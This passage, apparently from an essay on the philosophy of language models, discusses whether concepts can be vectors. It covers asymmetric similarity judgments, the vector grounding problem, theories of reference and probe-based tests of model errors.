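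Whether this is systematic enough depends partly on the standard. People are not perfectly systematic either, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why thought has to be systematic, and training only makes a network likely to be systematic. The other half of the dilemma matters less for the view that concepts are vectors. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that vectors may implement symbols. If so, a concept would still be a vector, but concepts would combine by the rules of a symbolic system.

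### North Korea and China

A distance is the same in both directions, but similarity judgments often aren't. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people would rather say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. He proposed that people compare lists of features:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has).

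If α is larger than β, the features of the thing people are asking about matter more. Suppose someone knows three facts about North Korea and ten about China, including two that are true of both. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 2 − 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.4. The similarity of China to North Korea is 2 − 6.4 − 0.2 = −4.6.

Cosine similarity can't reproduce this asymmetry, because it doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors. But a language model's predictions can be asymmetric. If 1,000 passages mention North Korea, 20,000 mention China and 200 mention both, then China appears in 20 percent of the passages that mention North Korea, while North Korea appears in only 1 percent of those that mention China. The model's predictions can reflect this difference because it compares a hidden state for one word with the unembedding vector of another, and reversing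 the words changes both vectors. Piantadosi and colleagues add that prototype models can also produce asymmetric judgments.

Tversky's finding therefore refutes the idea that similarity is just the distance between two concept vectors, but concepts could still be vectors. Whether a particular model's asymmetries match people's has to be tested.

### Heat or talk of heat

A model could meet all of these requirements and still have a vector for "hot" that encodes only how people use the word. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for symbols in 1990. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one symbol after another without learning what any of them refers to.

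Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models, seemingly "trapped in a carousel of numbers", face the same problem with vectors. They ask how vectors can refer to things in the world without people interpreting them. Connecting word vectors to images isn't enough by itself, because it links one representation to another without explaining how the images come to represent anything.

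Their answer comes from theories of how animal brains represent things. First, an internal state has to carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough, because every effect carries information about its cause, and a representation must be able to be wrong. The second condition is therefore that the state exists because carrying this information was useful. For example, some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges helped animals survive. When an optical illusion makes these neurons respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the world because they are failing to do what they evolved to do.

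Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet both conditions. People who have felt heat wrote the training texts, so the texts carry information about heat. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it. For the second condition, they point to the training after next-word prediction, which teaches models to give answers that people rate as helpful and accurate. If correct answers about melting points get better ratings, this training favors internal states that carry information about melting points. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains, such as the board positions in the Othello model, but they don't claim that such a model understands anything.

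Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that the raters provide the model's connection to the world. A frog that mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, while a model succeeds if its words satisfy a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer a similar worry by distinguishing a meaning's origin from whether it now depends on an interpreter. People also acquire many of their concepts from others. But the objection is stronger where raters are wrong. If they consistently reward a popular mistake about heat, training favors states that track raters' beliefs about heat, and these may differ from states that track heat.

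Other theories of meaning lead to different answers. Some philosophers hold that a name refers through a chain of uses that goes back to the thing named, even for speakers who know almost nothing about it. Millière and Buckner describe arguments that language models could join such chains, and a dispute over whether this requires an intention to use the word as others do. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that reference is central to meaning. The phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, has a meaning although there are no such machines. They argue that meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts, and that text reveals this role well. This view brings back the problem of collateral information, because if a concept's relations determine its meaning, learning anything new about dogs might change what "dog" means.

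### What word vectors lack

Lake and Murphy focus less on reference in principle than on what people do with words. They concluded that the language models of 2020 were fairly good at predicting which words people find similar, but too closely tied to patterns in text. They argue that a psychological theory of meaning should also explain how people describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words, and change their beliefs based on what others tell them.

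Several of these gaps have narrowed. Current models describe pictures and carry out instructions. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models trained on a combination of images, language and movement. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, which is closer to the frog's situation.

The criticism still applies to static vectors. Reading that umbrellas fail in winds over 18 knots can change a model's later hidden states, but not its static vector for "umbrella". So whatever plays the role of a belief about umbrellas must involve more than that vector.

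### Getting it wrong

Millière and Buckner describe a test that uses a model's errors, in addition to the usual tests with probes and steering. Suppose a model wrongly chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. If its hidden state misrepresents the subject as plural, a probe for number should read "plural", and moving the state toward "singular" should correct the verb.

The same test could work for temperature. Suppose a model wrongly outputs that a cool star is colder than a hot day. Researchers could check whether its hidden state for the star lies on the cold side of the temperature direction, and whether moving the state toward "hot" corrects the answer. If both are true, the state caused the error. But calling the state mistaken assumes that its function is to represent the star's temperature. If its function is only to predict how people use "cool" and "hot", it may have worked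 correctly.
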